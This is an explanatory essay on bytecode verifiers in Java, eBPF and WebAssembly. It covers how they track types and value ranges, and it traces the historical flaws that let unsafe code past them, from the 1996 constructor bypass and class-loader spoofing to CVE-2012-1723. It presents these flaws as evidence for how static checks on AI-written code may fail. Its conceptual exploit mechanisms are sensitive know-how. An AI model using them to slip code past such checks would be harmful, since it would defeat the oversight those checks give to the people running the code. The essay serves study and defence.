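# Bytecode verifiers for untrusted code: their flaws in Java, eBPF and WebAssembly, and what these predict for checks on AI-written code

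## What a bytecode verifier checks and promises

Bytecode is a program in a compact instruction set for a virtual machine, which is a computer implemented in software. An interpreter can execute the instructions one at a time, or a compiler can translate them into machine code, the instructions of a real processor. A bytecode verifier inspects the program before it runs and accepts or rejects it. Systems use verifiers when they must run untrusted code and checking every step as it runs would be too slow. Once the verifier has shown that a kind of error cannot occur, the system can skip the test for that error while the program runs.

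Sun Microsystems introduced Java in 1995, and Web browsers soon used it to run applets, small programs delivered with Web pages. Linux added eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) in 2014, which lets users load their own programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) contrasts this approach with the popular alternatives of bypassing or replacing the kernel. WebAssembly came to browsers in 2017 as a format for fast, low-level code, such as the output of C and C++ compilers. Its designers call the verifier a validator.

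A bytecode verifier is a static gate, meaning a check that reads code and admits or rejects it without running it. Static gates are one way to run AI-written code without trusting whatever wrote it. Attackers and researchers have spent years looking for programs that the Java, eBPF and WebAssembly verifiers wrongly admit, and the flaws they found are evidence of where a new gate for AI-written code is likely to fail.

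### One program, from its author to the processor

Suppose a programmer wants to sort network traffic by protocol. An Ethernet packet starts with a 14-byte header, whose last two bytes (bytes 12 and 13, counting from zero) identify the protocol. The programmer writes a few lines of C that test whether the packet has at least 14 bytes and then read those two. A compiler on the programmer's own computer turns the C into eBPF bytecode, which the programmer passes to the kernel through the bpf() system call. The kernel analyses the program before loading it, as *bpf(2)* in the Linux man-pages describes. Linux allows only privileged users to load this kind of program, but the kernel still verifies it.

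The example comes from the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, and its relevant part is six instructions long. Registers, named r0 to r5 here, are small storage cells that hold the values the virtual machine is working on. When the program starts, r1 holds the address of a kernel structure that describes the packet.

| Step | What the instruction does | What the verifier records afterwards |
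|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads the address of the packet's end into r4 | r4 marks the end of the packet |
| 2 | Loads the address of the packet's start into r3 | r3 points to the packet, with no bytes yet safe to read |
| 3 | Copies r3 to r5 | r5 is the same as r3 |
| 4 | Adds 14 to r5 | r5 points 14 bytes past the start |
| 5 | Jumps away if r5 lies beyond r4 | If there is no jump, 14 bytes from r3 are safe to read |
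| 6 | Reads the two bytes at r3 + 12 into r0 | r0 holds a number from 0 to 65,535 |

The right-hand column shows the abstract state, the verifier's summary of all the values that registers and memory might hold at a given point in the program. Before any packet arrives, the verifier steps through the instructions using these summaries in place of values. At step 5 it considers two paths, one for packets that are too short and one for the rest. On the second path, step 6 reads bytes 12 and 13, which are within the 14 readable bytes, so the verifier accepts the read. If step 4 used 13 instead of 14, the summary would show only 13 readable bytes, numbered 0 to 12, and the verifier would reject the program because step 6 would read one byte too far.

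The three systems' summaries differ in how much they record. Java's verifier records the type of each value, such as whole number or reference to an object of a certain class. eBPF's also records the range in which a number lies and which of its bits are known. WebAssembly's first version needs to distinguish only four types of number. In all three, the summary must cover every value that can occur. If it omits one, the verifier can apply its rules correctly, but to a situation other than the one the program will meet.

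After the verifier accepts the program, the JIT (just-in-time) compiler turns its bytecode into machine code when the program is loaded or run. The compiler can emit the memory read in step 6 without a test around it, which makes the program faster. But the compiler must preserve the meaning of every instruction exactly. If it miscalculated the distance of the jump in step 5, a short packet could send execution to the read that the jump was meant to avoid, and the processor would be running a program that nobody had verified. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the compiler as a security boundary separate from the verifier.

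Then packets arrive and the machine code runs. A useful program also calls kernel functions and keeps its counts in maps, which are tables the kernel stores for it. The verifier checks that the program passes valid arguments to these functions. It does not ensure that the functions themselves work properly, that two processors can safely use one table at the same moment, or that one part of the kernel won't discard an object another part is still using. Chen and colleagues place such failures in the runtime, the last stage an eBPF program passes through. These failures can occur even when the verifier and compiler are both correct.

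### Soundness, and the two ways to be wrong

A verifier is sound if every program it accepts is safe in the sense that the verifier promises. Accepting an unsafe program is a false acceptance, and rejecting a safe one is a false rejection. For example, if a network carried only packets longer than 14 bytes, the packet reader would be safe without step 5, but the verifier would still reject the program because it has no information about the network. Coglio (2003), in *Improving the official specification of Java bytecode verification*, traced both errors to inadequate official rules, which may lead one implementation to allow security breaches and another to reject legal programs.

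No verifier that always finishes can avoid both accepting unsafe programs and rejecting safe ones. Take any harmless program and append a forbidden memory read, so that the read happens only if the original program comes to an end. The combination is unsafe exactly when the original halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program. A verifier that always finishes and never admits an unsafe program must therefore reject some safe ones. Limits on how long a program may run, such as those in eBPF, remove the logical obstacle but leave a practical one. About a billion paths run through 30 consecutive two-way branches, and a single 64-bit register can hold 2^64 different values, so the verifier has to work with summaries, which lose detail. *Low Level Security in Java*, Frank Yellin's account of Sun's original verifier, calls it "extremely conservative"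 and accepts that a cleverer theorem prover would pass some files that it rejects. Rejecting safe programs is the better error, because the author can add a redundant test or rewrite a few lines, and nothing dangerous has run. After a false acceptance, the dangerous program runs with the protective tests already removed, and an attacker needs to find only one such program to use it against every machine that has the same verifier. But a verifier that rejects fewer safe programs has to reason more finely, which takes more code that must itself be right.

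What "safe" covers varies from one system to another. WebAssembly has the most exact statement, a theorem about its type system, the set of rules that assigns a type to every instruction's inputs and outputs. Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues (2018), in *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly*, showed that a valid program can behave in only these ways:

- it finishes with results of the expected types;
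- it traps, which means that it stops at once with an error;
- it runs forever.

The list of permitted outcomes includes running forever but not undefined behaviour, in which a program does something the rules don't cover. A WebAssembly module that loops endlessly therefore breaks no promise, and a browser has to deal with it by other means. The eBPF verifier has a stricter task because an endless program inside the kernel could stall the machine. The first pass described in the kernel documentation therefore rejects loops, although later kernels accept loops that the verifier can show will end. Java's verifier is closer to WebAssembly's. Yellin named the exhaustion of a machine's resources among the harms that users fear from downloaded code, but his verifier's constraints concern types, registers and the stack, which holds the temporary values that Java instructions take as inputs.

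None of the three guarantees that a program does what its author intended or what its user would want. Leroy's survey *Java bytecode verification* uses a short factorial method as its example. If its multiplication instruction were replaced with an addition, the answers would be wrong, but the verifier would still accept the method because both instructions take two integers and leave one. Leroy also warns that verification alone does not make execution secure, because the virtual machine must still check array bounds and null references at run time, and the library must still decide who may open a file.

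These dependencies make up the trusted computing base: all the code that must be correct for the safety promise to hold. For the packet reader it contains the verifier, the JIT compiler and the kernel functions that the program calls, together with the parts of the kernel on which those rely. The C compiler is outside it, and so is the author. For Java, the Polish security researchers behind Last Stage of Delirium's *Java and Java Virtual Machine security vulnerabilities and their exploitation techniques* (2002) singled out three components as the most crucial:

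- the class loader, which fetches the code and keeps a download from passing itself off as part of the system;
- the verifier;
- the security manager, which rules on requests for files and network connections.

By the definition above, Java's JIT compiler and the vendor's own library of Java classes also belong on the list. Most Java implementations of that time loaded the library without verifying it because its source was trusted.

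WebAssembly's soundness theorem does not eliminate this base. *Soundness*, a section of the official specification, claims type safety and memory safety "with respect to the WebAssembly semantics", meaning for the virtual machine as the specification defines it. The theorem does not show that a browser's implementation behaves like that machine.

### Why systems check bytecode and not source code

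Yellin gave two reasons to check Java bytecode again after the compiler has already performed strict type checks. First, browsers download class files, the units in which Java bytecode travels, without seeing the source, and nothing in a class file shows whether an honest compiler or an adversary produced it. The second reason is version skew. A class may have compiled correctly against another class whose owner has since removed a method or made a public field private, so the compiler's checks are out of date even though no one acted maliciously. The Java Virtual Machine Specification's *4.10 Verification of class Files* contains the same two arguments.

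Bytecode gives the host a single small language to check, whatever language the program was written in. The host could instead demand source code and compile it on arrival, but that would add a full compiler for each source language to the trusted computing base. Yellin pointed out that his verifier does not depend on the Java compiler and would certify code compiled from other languages if it met the same structural rules. WebAssembly's designers made language independence a goal from the start and chose not to favour any one style of programming.

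Machine code is harder to check than bytecode because it moves bytes between addresses without recording which bytes are a number and which are the address of an object. A Java method could carry a ready-made machine-code version for a given processor, but HotJava, Sun's own browser, ignored these versions when they came from the network because it could not verify them. Java bytecode has separate instructions for whole numbers, fractions and object references, and it refers to fields and methods by name, so a checker can follow the types through it.

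Checking types and stack height once, when code is loaded, also saves time. A "defensive" virtual machine instead tests the type of every operand and the height of the stack at each instruction, which Leroy judges significantly slower. Rossberg and colleagues measured WebAssembly validation at 75 to 150 megabytes a second on one thread of a then-modern workstation, which they considered about fast enough to keep up with a network connection.

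### What a failure gives an attacker

Many of the errors that verifiers exist to prevent are cases of type confusion, in which a program treats a value of one type as another. In an example from the kernel documentation, a program of four instructions puts the number 1 in a register and then uses the register as a memory address. The verifier rejects the program because 1 is only a number. If it didn't, whoever wrote such a program could choose the number and so the memory address. In Java the confusion is usually between two classes of object. Last Stage of Delirium explain that if a program can handle an object of one class as if it belonged to another, it gets around the rules on who may use which fields and methods, because the machine applies the rules of the wrong class. The program may then be able to use private fields.

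The consequences depend on where the program runs and who was allowed to submit it.

| | Java | eBPF | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 1995 | 2014 | 2017 |
| Who submits the code | Any website the user visits, through applets; also suppliers of smart-card programs | Administrators; since Linux 4.4 also ordinary users, for limited programs, unless a setting blocks them | Any website the user visits; also customers of other services that embed it |
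| What the verifier checks before the code runs | Operand types, stack height, jump targets, initialisation of registers and objects | Kinds and ranges of values, bounds of memory accesses, arguments to kernel functions, termination | Operand types, stack layout, nesting of jumps, references to functions and variables |
| What remains for run-time checks | Array bounds, empty references, access to files and network | Little: the program must itself contain tests such as step 5, and the verifier insists on them | Every access to the module's memory; the type of a function that the program picks by number |
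| What an attacker gains from a failure | Escape from the sandbox, with the rights of the person running the browser | Access to kernel memory, and from there possibly control of the machine | Escape from the module's own memory into the surrounding browser or service |

The row on run-time checks explains much of the difference in risk. WebAssembly catches wrong memory addresses while the program runs, so Rossberg and colleagues could say that a hostile module can at worst make a mess of its own data, provided that the engine is correct. eBPF usually has no run-time check to catch errors in the verifier's arithmetic. If the verifier records 14 readable bytes where there are only 10, a program can read past the end.

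The row on authors matters most for eBPF. An administrator who gets a bad program past the verifier already had wide powers over the machine, but an ordinary user who does so can gain rights they were not given, typically those of the administrator (root), which is called privilege escalation. Michael Kerrisk, the maintainer of the Linux manual pages, recorded that before version 4.4 of the kernel every use of the bpf() call needed administrator rights. From 4.4 onwards, unprivileged users could load restricted socket filters, which are programs that inspect the traffic on a network connection. These users could call only a few kernel functions and could not store kernel addresses in maps.

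When someone reports a security flaw in widely used software, it usually receives a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The number consists of a year and a serial number, and it lets vendors, researchers and administrators know they are discussing the same flaw. Chen and colleagues found that developers fix many security problems in the Linux kernel without any CVE number, so they gathered problems from CVE records, fixes in the kernel's source code, and reports from syzbot, an automated service that tests the kernel. A count of CVE numbers for eBPF is therefore likely to be too low, and readers cannot tell from the catalogue alone how many flaws are missing.

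## Java's type check and the flaws that broke it

The Java verifier checks one method at a time (a method is a named piece of a class's code). Besides the stack, which holds instructions' inputs and results, each method has numbered local variables for its arguments and values saved for later. The verifier records only the types of these values, so its abstract state before each instruction is the height of the stack and the type of each stack slot and local variable.

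### The data-flow algorithm

Last Stage of Delirium describes the four passes of Java verification. The first checks the format of the class file. The second checks the class's declarations, for example that it does not extend a class marked as non-extendable. The third checks the instructions of each method. The fourth runs later, when the program first uses a field or method of another class, and confirms that the field or method exists.

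The third pass is the most complex. It uses data-flow analysis, which carries facts about a program along all its possible paths without running it. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It sets the state before the first instruction: an empty stack, and local variables with the types that the method declares for its arguments. It marks the first instruction.
2. It takes a marked instruction, removes the mark and tests whether the state meets the instruction's requirements. Integer addition, for example, needs two integers on top of the stack. If the test fails, the verifier rejects the class.
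3. It works out the state after the instruction and passes this state to every instruction that could run next. Most instructions have one successor, and a conditional jump has two. An instruction in a region that an exception handler protects has the handler as a further successor, because an error there sends execution to the handler.
4. A successor without a state takes over the new one, and the verifier marks it. If the successor already has a state, the verifier merges the two and marks the successor only if the merged state differs from its old one.
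5. It goes back to step 2 until no marks remain.

For two paths to merge, their stacks must have the same height. Two references to objects of different classes merge into a reference to the nearest class that both extend. Null, the empty reference, fits every class, so null and a String merge into a String. If a local variable holds an integer on one path and a reference on the other, the verifier marks it unusable and rejects any later instruction that reads it. If the same mismatch occurs on the stack, the verifier rejects the code immediately. Each merge can only make a type more general, and every class has a finite number of classes above it, so the process always ends.

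An example method takes three arguments: an integer n, a reference s to a String and a reference d to a Date. It returns s if n is 0 and d otherwise, and its declared return type is Object, the class that every other Java class extends.

| Step | What the instruction does | Types on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pushes n | integer |
| 2 | Removes n and jumps to step 5 unless n was 0 | none |
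| 3 | Pushes s | String |
| 4 | Jumps to step 6 | String |
| 5 | Pushes d | Date |
| 6 | Returns the reference on top of the stack | (the method ends) |

Two paths meet at step 6, one with a String on the stack and one with a Date. The nearest class that both extend is Object, which is the method's declared return type, so the verifier accepts the method. If the declared return type were String, the verifier would reject the method, even if every caller passed 0.

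If step 5 pushed n instead of d, the stack at step 6 would hold a String on one path and an integer on the other. No type covers both, so the verifier would reject the method. It would also reject a shorter, jump-free method that pushes n and returns it as a reference, because its second instruction needs a reference and the stack holds an integer. Without these checks, either method would let a caller forge the address of an object.

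The verifier needs the marks because of loops. Suppose a variable holds a String when a loop begins and a Date at the end of each round. The verifier first checks the loop's body with a String in the variable. At the jump back to the start, the variable holds a Date, so the verifier merges the two types into Object and checks the body again. An instruction in the body that needs the variable to hold a String passes the first check but fails the second.

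### Subroutines

In Java, a finally block holds clean-up code that must run however the preceding code ends. Early compilers turned the block into a subroutine so one copy of the clean-up code could serve several places in the method. The instruction jsr pushes the address of the next instruction and jumps to the subroutine. The subroutine stores this return address in a local variable and ends with the instruction ret, which jumps back to that address.

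The ordinary merging rule is too strict for subroutines. Suppose one caller keeps an integer in variable 4, another keeps a String there, and the subroutine never touches that variable. The two callers' states merge at the subroutine's first instruction, which makes variable 4 unusable. Neither caller could then use the variable after the return, so the verifier would reject harmless code produced by Sun's compiler. To avoid this, the verifier tracks which variables the subroutine uses and restores all the others to the types they had in the caller.

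To apply this rule, the verifier must determine which call a given ret returns from, so it must treat return addresses that point to different places as different types. It must also work out which instructions belong to the subroutine, although the bytecode does not mark where a subroutine ends. One subroutine can call another, and an exception can exit both at once.

Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, recalled an early attempt to build a secure subset of Fortran. It failed because its implementors had not thought through all the consequences of one construct, the assigned GOTO. That construct jumps to an address held in a variable, as Java's ret instruction does.

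### Objects that are not ready for use

A Java program creates an object in two stages. The instruction new reserves the memory and pushes a reference to it onto the stack. Later the program calls a constructor, a method that fills in the object's contents. In between, the program computes the constructor's arguments and usually copies the reference, because the call uses one up.

The verifier gives the fresh reference a special type, uninitialised, which permits almost no operations. Once the constructor has returned, the verifier must change the type of every copy of the reference, so it has to track which references point to the same object. It does this by labelling each uninitialised type with the position of the `new` instruction that produced it. This label is ambiguous in a loop, where the same instruction creates an object in each iteration. If a reference to an uninitialised object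 survived into the next iteration, a constructor call on the second object would make the verifier treat both as initialised. The verifier therefore has to ensure that no such reference remains usable when the instruction runs again.

A similar rule applies inside a constructor. The object under construction stays uninitialised until the constructor has called another constructor, either of the same class or of its superclass, the class it extends. The constructor must make this call on every path by which it can return normally.

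Java's access control relied on that rule. Last Stage of Delirium explain that applets were not allowed to create their own class loaders. The constructor of the basic class loader enforced the ban by checking permission with the security manager. An applet that extended the class loader and skipped this constructor, or ignored its refusal, would have a class loader without permission.

### From working out types to checking them

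In Java 6, released in 2006, the compiler took over the hard part of the verifier's work. It adds a table named StackMapTable to the class file, which lists the types on the stack and in the local variables at every point that a jump or an exception can reach. The verifier goes through the method once, from top to bottom. Wherever a path leads to a listed point, the verifier checks that the current types fit the entry, and when it reaches that point, it continues with the entry's types. It therefore never has to merge two states or visit a loop twice.

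The table comes from the same untrusted author as the code, but the verifier doesn't need to trust it. In the example above, the table would list one Object on the stack at step 6. If an attacker wrote String there instead, the Date that arrives from step 5 would not fit, and the verifier would reject the method. As long as the verifier checks every path into a point in the code, a false entry for that point can at worst make it reject a safe method.

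The Java Virtual Machine Specification requires this check for class files in the format of Java 7 and later, and it bans jsr and ret from them, so compilers copy the clean-up code to each place that needs it. But a class file states its own format version, and virtual machines still accept older versions, which they check with the older algorithm. An attacker can choose an old version number, so both algorithms remain in the trusted computing base. Researchers have since built machine-checked models of both.

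### 1996 and 1997: constructors and mutated class files

Dean and colleagues at Princeton University published their analysis of Java only a few months after browsers began running it. They pointed out that Java relies only on types to keep applets away from the security manager. Applets and the manager share one memory space, so a hole in the type check exposes the manager too.

They also corrected a claim in Java's documentation that a check at load time can settle whether bytecode is safe. Java allows an array of Strings to be passed to a method that accepts an array of Objects, and that method may try to store a Date in it. Without a further check, other code could then find a Date where it expects a String. The verifier cannot determine which kind of array the method will receive, so the virtual machine has to test each such store while the program runs. They concluded that other parts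 of the system must be correct too.

The Princeton group's verifier flaw of March 1996 concerned constructors. Last Stage of Delirium describe a constructor that called the superclass's constructor inside a protected region and caught the exception when that call failed. The Java language forbids this, but Sun's verifier accepted it in bytecode. The verifier treated the object as initialised because the path included a call to the superclass's constructor. When that call failed at run time, the applet still kept the unfinished object. The verifier lacked a rule that an object stays uninitialised on the path from a failed constructor call to its exception handler.

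Sun's repair added a private variable to the class loader and the security manager to record whether construction had succeeded. Two months later, in May 1996, Tom Cargill found that the virtual machine let a class implement an interface, a list of methods that must all be public, with a private method inherited from its parent. Under certain conditions, code outside the parent class could then call the private method. A private method set Sun's new variable, so the flaw also defeated the repair.

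Sirer, McDirmid and Bershad, at the University of Washington, took a more systematic approach in *Security Flaws in SUN JDK 1.1.1 and 1.0.2* (1997). (The JDK is the Java Development Kit, Sun's package of Java software.) They ran a few thousand deliberately altered class files through both Sun's verifier and one they had written for a project named Kimera, then compared the results. The files exercised about 75 per cent of the rules in their own verifier, and the test run of 23 April exposed 24 flaws in Sun's.

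Six of the 24 concerned type safety, eleven concerned forbidden combinations of labels such as private and final, and seven concerned the validity of instructions and files. The worst was a variant of the forgery in the example above. It let an applet store a number of type long or double where an object reference belonged, and the group used it to reach any object in a version 1.0.2 virtual machine. Another flaw let a method declare room for fewer local variables than it had arguments. It also affected the newer version 1.1.1 and prompted Sun to issue a security patch.

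The group rated several of the 24 flaws as weaknesses or ambiguities rather than holes. For version 1.0.2 it used a command-line tool, which Sun later said was not a reliable test of what a browser would accept. *Securing Java*, a book by Gary McGraw and Edward Felten, records that 15 of the 24 were present in version 1.1.1, and that the project found 17 flaws in Microsoft's verifier. Last Stage of Delirium's history places all the repairs in JDK 1.1 and Internet Explorer 4.0, but the 15 flaws still present in 1.1.1 cannot have been fixed in 1.1. Still, by testing a few thousand altered files, the group had found more errors in the verifier than two years of public scrutiny had, and it wrote that its list was by no means exhaustive.

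### Two classes with one name

The verifier checks one class at a time, and each class refers to others by name. Different class loaders can attach the same name to different classes, so two unrelated applets can each contain a class called Menu. In June 1996 David Hopwood found that the virtual machines of Sun and Microsoft compared classes by name alone. According to Last Stage of Delirium, his attack needed two cooperating applets. Each defined a class C, but a field that held an object reference in one version held an integer in the other. When one applet passed a C object to the other, the receiving applet treated it as its own version of C.

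The vendors repaired this by treating two classes as the same only if both the name and the loader matched. Cases remained in which the virtual machine never made the comparison. Saraswat (1999), in *Java is not type-safe*, described a major security bug in the type system of Java, and named class loaders and the spoofing of types as its subject. (An archive posted the report in 1999, two years after Saraswat wrote it.)

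Last Stage of Delirium show how such a confusion arises. Two loaders share a class, Dummy, which has a field of type Spoofed. Each loader has its own version of Spoofed, and the two versions give one of its fields different types. Code from the second loader receives a Dummy object from the first and reads its Spoofed field. The verifier checks that code against the second loader's Spoofed, but the object in the field is an instance of the first loader's version. Neither loader's code contains a faulty instruction, so examining any one class alone would not reveal the problem.

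The missing rule concerned pairs of class loaders, and the Java Virtual Machine Specification now includes it as "loading constraints". When code from one loader refers to a field or method of a class from another, every class name in the declaration of that field or method must mean the same class to both loaders. If it doesn't, the virtual machine stops with an error when it links the two. The specification thus leaves part of type safety to a check that runs after the verifier has read the instructions.

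Even the verifier's built-in assumptions needed such protection. It assumes that the object an exception handler receives belongs to a subclass of Throwable, the system class from which all Java exceptions descend. In 1998 the Princeton group found that one of Netscape's class loaders let a program supply its own definition of Throwable. Combined with a flaw found by Mark LaDue, which let applets create class loaders, this allowed type confusion. Sun then added a check that every class uses the system's own Throwable.

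### 1999: code that the analysis never visited

An applet could mount a class loader attack only after using another flaw to obtain a class loader. The flaws of 1999 did not require that step. In April of that year, McGraw and Felten announced in *Security Hole in Java 2 (and JDK 1.1.x)* (McGraw, 1999) that Karsten Sohr of the University of Marburg had found a way past Sun's verifier. Under some circumstances, the verifier failed to check all the code it was supposed to check, so a malicious web page could take control of a visitor's machine. McGraw lists twelve combinations of product and operating system on which the attack worked, including versions of Sun's JDK ranging from 1.1.5 to 1.2 and of Netscape's browser ranging from 4.02 to 4.5. The attack failed against Microsoft's Visual J++ 6.0.

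Three years later Last Stage of Delirium published the cause. In Sohr's method the last instruction throws an exception, and the protected region around it ends exactly where the method's code ends. Sun's verifier did not follow the path from such a region to its handler. The handler's instructions therefore never received a state or a mark, and when no marks remained, the verifier accepted the method as safe. At run time the exception led to the unchecked instructions, which returned an object of one class as if it belonged to another. The error was in step 3 of the algorithm, in the list of successors. The algorithm also could not distinguish checked code from code it had never reached.

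In October 1999 Sohr found the opposite error in Microsoft's verifier. An instruction in a protected region can lead either to the next instruction or to the exception handler, but for certain arrangements of code the verifier followed only the path to the handler. On that path a variable still held null, which is valid for every class, so the method's result appeared to have the correct type. When the program ran, the next instructions put an object of another class into the variable before the program reached the handler.

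Last Stage of Delirium had found an error of their own that year in how Microsoft's Internet Explorer 4.01 verified subroutines. The verifier did not distinguish between return addresses, so if a program swapped two of them on the stack, the verifier followed ret to the wrong caller. Along that path it checked instructions that never run, which put null into the variable that the method returns. The verifier therefore accepted the result, although at run time the variable still held an object of another class. Paul Haar found a fourth flaw of 1999 in Sun's Java versions 1.1 to 1.1.7. It allowed a program to construct classes that escaped verification, but nobody published the details.

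All the errors whose causes are known involve how the verifier works out where execution goes next. The table that Java 6 introduced helps because the newer verifier goes through every instruction in order, whether or not it has found a path there, so a missing successor no longer leaves instructions unread. A missing successor could still leave the types at an exception handler untested, because the verifier must still work out which states can reach each entry in the table.

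### 2002: calls to the superclass

The next flaw affected several vendors' products. Tenable's *CVE-2002-0076* (2002), an entry in the security company's database, describes an illegal cast that lets an applet escape the sandbox and execute commands. It lists Microsoft's virtual machine and Netscape's browser up to version 6.2.1. The date, vendors and versions match those of a flaw that the company Trusted Logic found in 2001 and that Last Stage of Delirium explain in detail.

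The flaw involved the instruction invokespecial, which a class uses to call its superclass's version of a method. Suppose class A extends B, B extends C, and D also extends C. An invokespecial instruction in A names a method of C and is given a D object. The faulty verifiers accepted this because D extends C. At run time, however, the virtual machine treats the instruction as a call from A to its own superclass, so it runs B's version of the method on the D object. When that version reads a field, it reads from the location where a B object would store it and gets whatever data a D object has there. The verifiers should have required the object to belong to the calling class or a class that extends it, but they checked it against the class named in the instruction.

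Last Stage of Delirium also published new flaws in September 2002, two of which brought back the constructor problem of 1996. Microsoft's verifier correctly handled a constructor that called the superclass's constructor inside a protected region, but missed the case in which the constructor called another constructor of its own class, which then called the superclass's. If the superclass's constructor threw an exception to refuse the object's creation, the first constructor could catch it and return normally. Sun and Netscape's verifier went through a constructor's instructions in a straight line and counted a call to the superclass's constructor even when no path led to that call. A class could therefore place the required call in dead code and never make it.

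They stressed that the new flaws they had found were in implementations of Java, not in its design. This is true of the two constructor flaws, because the rule about constructors had been known since 1996. But Hopwood's and Saraswat's findings concerned the meaning of a class name, and Coglio traced some errors to the official rules for verification. Sun, Microsoft and Netscape had each got the constructor rule wrong in at least one version, which suggests that it is hard to implement.

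Secrecy made these flaws harder to learn from. Last Stage of Delirium complained that vendors and researchers had kept the details of serious flaws secret for years, and thought this led users to trust Java too much. Sun built its fix for the invokespecial flaw in September 2001, about six months before it issued a warning.

### 2012: a check that the machine remembered too well

Some checks wait until a program first uses a field of another class, which avoids loading classes the program may never need. The flaw in CVE-2012-1723 lay in these postponed checks. Schierl's *CVE-2012-1723* explains it from the published repair. Java has two instructions that read and write static fields, which belong to the class as a whole, and two that read and write instance fields, of which each object has its own copy. All four require the field to be accessible. The writing instructions must also check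 that the field is not final, meaning fixed once it has a value. Each instruction must also check that the field is of the kind it handles, static or instance.

HotSpot, the main virtual machine for Java, did these checks when it prepared a method for compilation into machine code. To save time, it recorded a successful check with the field itself and skipped the checks for later instructions that used the same field. If the first instruction read the field and the second wrote to it, HotSpot didn't test whether the field was final. If the first was a static instruction and the second an instance instruction, the second used the wrong memory location for the field and could load an object of another class.

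Each of the four checks was correct, but the cache reused the result of one for another. The error had been present since at least Java 1.4, released in 2002. Schierl wrote a working demonstration in about an hour and judged the flaw the most powerful cross-platform one at that time, because it affected every unpatched version since then. It did not depend on any feature of applets, so it also threatened servers that ran other people's Java code in a sandbox.

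### What attackers used

Verifier flaws were a small part of the public attacks on Java. For their 2016 paper *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The CVE numbers ran from 2003 to 2013, and 64 of the exploits targeted Oracle's Java (Oracle had taken over Sun), 22 IBM's and one Apple's. The team discarded the exploits it could not get to work, reduced the rest to their essential code and combined equivalent ones, which left 61.

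Of the 61 exploits, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three disclosed information and two only stopped the machine from working. The team then broke each exploit into steps and grouped the steps into nine weaknesses. One exploit can use several of these weaknesses.

| Weakness | Exploits that use it (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Use of restricted classes, internal parts of the library closed to untrusted code | 32 |
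| Loading of classes that should be out of reach | 31 |
| Definition of a new class with full rights | 31 |
| Access to private fields and methods through reflection, the library's tools for inspecting code | 28 |
| Confused deputies | 22 |
| Methods that check only their immediate caller | 22 |
| Method handles, a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Serialization (storing and rebuilding objects) and type confusion | 9 |
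| Code that runs with the library's own rights | 7 |

A confused deputy is trusted code that an outsider can cause to act on their behalf. Some Java library methods look only at their immediate caller and skip a permission check if that caller is part of the library. An applet that called such a method directly would face the check, but it could avoid the check by getting another library class to make the call. Holzinger and colleagues estimated that changing or replacing these methods would have disabled 22 of the 61 exploits. All the code in such an attack can be well typed, so even a perfect verifier would accept it.

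The study does not count verifier flaws separately. The closest measure is type confusion, the usual result of a verifier flaw, which four of the 61 exploits (about 7 per cent) used. This measure is imperfect because mistakes in the library can also cause type confusion. The table also partly reflects what one company's researchers chose to look for, since 52 of the 87 original exploits came from Security Explorations.

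A different study suggests the opposite. *Twenty years of Escaping the Java Sandbox* (Eauvidoum and disk noise, 2021) reports that Gorenc and Spelman examined 120 Java vulnerabilities in 2013. Unsafe use of reflection was the most common kind, but attackers exploited type confusion the most. Both results can be true because library flaws were more numerous, while a single flaw like CVE-2012-1723 worked on so many versions that criminals had good reason to prefer it. A count of distinct exploits therefore understates the harm that a few verifier flaws can do.

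Holzinger and colleagues found that many of the vendors' patches closed the reported hole but left its cause in place, so attackers could replace the blocked part of an exploit with a similar one. An exploit for CVE-2013-5838, written for Java 7, still worked on a release of Java 8 with minor changes. They considered the library's trust in its immediate caller a design weakness and thought the defences needed a redesign in several places.

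### The end of the applet sandbox

From 2014 on, before Oracle acted, the developers of Chrome and Firefox disabled by default the plug-in interface through which Java ran. Eauvidoum and disk noise, who recount this, noted that research on sandbox escapes then declined but did not stop. Their examples include a type confusion flaw of 2018 and CVE-2017-3289, which they file under uninitialised instances, the same family as the Princeton constructor flaw of 1996. Because fewer people were looking, a shorter list of flaws after 2014 would be weak evidence that the verifier had improved.

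Oracle dropped its browser plug-in with Java 11 in 2018. It then dismantled what remained through a series of JEPs (JDK Enhancement Proposals), the documents in which Java's developers announce and justify large changes:

- JEP 411 declared the security manager obsolete in Java 17, in 2021.
- JEP 486 disabled it permanently in Java 24, in March 2025. Nobody can switch it on any more, either when Java starts or from a running program.
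- JEP 504 removed the Applet API, the classes on which every applet depends, in Java 26, in March 2026.

Oracle's main argument for removing the security manager was that hardly anyone used it. It had long ceased to be the chief protection for Java on users' computers, and few servers had ever relied on it. Its permissions were brittle and difficult to program with, it slowed programs down, and maintaining it took effort away from other work. Oracle's argument for removing applets was that neither browsers nor recent versions of Java could run them. Oracle recommends isolating untrusted Java code with tools outside the virtual machine, such as containers, which rely on the operating system.

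Java has kept the verifier, which still rejects damaged class files and classes that no longer match one another. This was Yellin's second reason for having it. In Java 24 and later, however, the author of an ordinary program gains very little if the verifier wrongly accepts it, because a valid program can already open files and start other programs with the rights of the person who runs it.

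## How the Linux eBPF verifier tracks numbers and pointers

Java's verifier can ignore the size of numbers because the virtual machine checks every array index while the program runs. An eBPF program usually gets no such check. It adds an offset, often one it has computed itself, to a memory address and reads from the resulting address. Adding 3 might keep the read inside the program's own table, while adding 3,000 might reach some other part of the kernel's memory. A type check cannot tell these apart because both add a whole number to a pointer, so the eBPF verifier must also work out which numbers each register can hold.

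Users attach eBPF programs to hooks, which are points in the kernel's code, such as where it receives a packet. The kernel runs the program each time execution reaches the hook. eBPF began with packet filtering, and Huang, Sampson and colleagues, in *SoK*, list performance monitoring, tracing and security enforcement among its later uses. They point out that helpers, the kernel functions these programs call, generally do not check their own arguments. If a program asks a helper to copy 100 bytes into a 64-byte buffer, only the verifier can prevent the overflow.

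### One path at a time

The verifier's first pass looks only at the program's jumps and rejects programs with unreachable instructions. The second pass starts at the first instruction and simulates the program using abstract states. At a conditional jump, it saves the state for one branch in a list, follows the other branch to the end of the program, and returns to the saved state later.

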